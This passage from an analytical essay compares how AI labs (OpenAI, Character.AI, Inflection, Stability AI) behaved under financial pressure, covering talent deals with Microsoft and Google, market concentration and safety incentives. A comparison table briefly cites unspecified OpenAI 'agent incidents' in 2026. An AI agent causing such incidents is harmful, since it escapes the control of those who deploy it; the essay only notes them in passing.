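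| Who hires the staff | Lead | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the race | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The leader | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The second lab | 0.1 | 0.2 |

So the same closure could make the race safer or more dangerous. The real cases did not fit the model neatly. Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models before it hired Inflection's team, and afterwards it began building its own large models under Suleyman. Inflection's exit therefore replaced a small competitor with one of the richest companies in the world. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, which helped Google catch up with OpenAI.

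Exit can also concentrate power. If every struggling lab ends up inside Microsoft, Google or Amazon, a few boards will decide how much testing is enough, and researchers who disagree with them will have fewer places to go. A government might find three companies easier to regulate than ten. Three companies could also agree more easily to slow down together, but they would be better able to resist regulation. Google and Microsoft arranged their deals as licences and hiring rather than ordinary takeovers, which made it harder for competition authorities to stop them. Britain's authority examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger anyway, and cleared it in September 2024.

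OpenAI can't leave so easily. Very few companies could pay anything like $1.25 trillion for it, and most of those that could would face objections from competition authorities. Its suppliers also have much more to lose than Stability AI's did. A supplier can forgive $100 million, but giving up a $300 billion contract would seriously damage Oracle. OpenAI could still cut its compute plans and train smaller models, as Chinese labs do with much less money and fewer chips, but then it would struggle to justify its valuation.

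### How the cases compare

The cases differ in when the worrying conduct happened and in what else the company could have done:

| Company | Worrying conduct | Money at that time | What it did when money was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent incidents, mostly in May and June 2026 | Plentiful | Chased quick revenue, with no known safety cut |
| Character.AI | Alleged harm to children in 2023 and 2024 | Recently raised $150 million | Licensed its technology to Google, restricted minors, went bankrupt |
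| Inflection | Nothing comparable | Recently raised $1.3 billion | Licensed its models to Microsoft, which hired most of its staff |
| Stability AI | Open release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 | No large investment yet | Replaced its leader, cut jobs, renegotiated its debts |

Owners' incentives also mattered. Investors in Inflection and Character.AI could get their money out through a deal with a technology giant, and the founders had excellent jobs waiting, so a reckless release would have put a good outcome at risk. OpenAI's shareholders have no such offer. The foundation that controls the company would also lose money if its OpenAI shares fell, so it might be less willing to accept a long delay than its mission suggests.

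OpenAI's case shows that a lab can pause while raising money, but not what OpenAI would do with only a month of cash left. Character.AI's case shows that money doesn't prevent harm, and Inflection's shows that a lab can give up before it is desperate for money. Of the four, only Stability AI might have taken a risk because it was short of money, and its founder's beliefs explain that risk at least as well.

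These are also the companies whose troubles became public. If a lab secretly skipped its tests to win a funding round and nothing went wrong, it would now be rich and have a clean record, and outsiders would count it as evidence that money makes labs safe.
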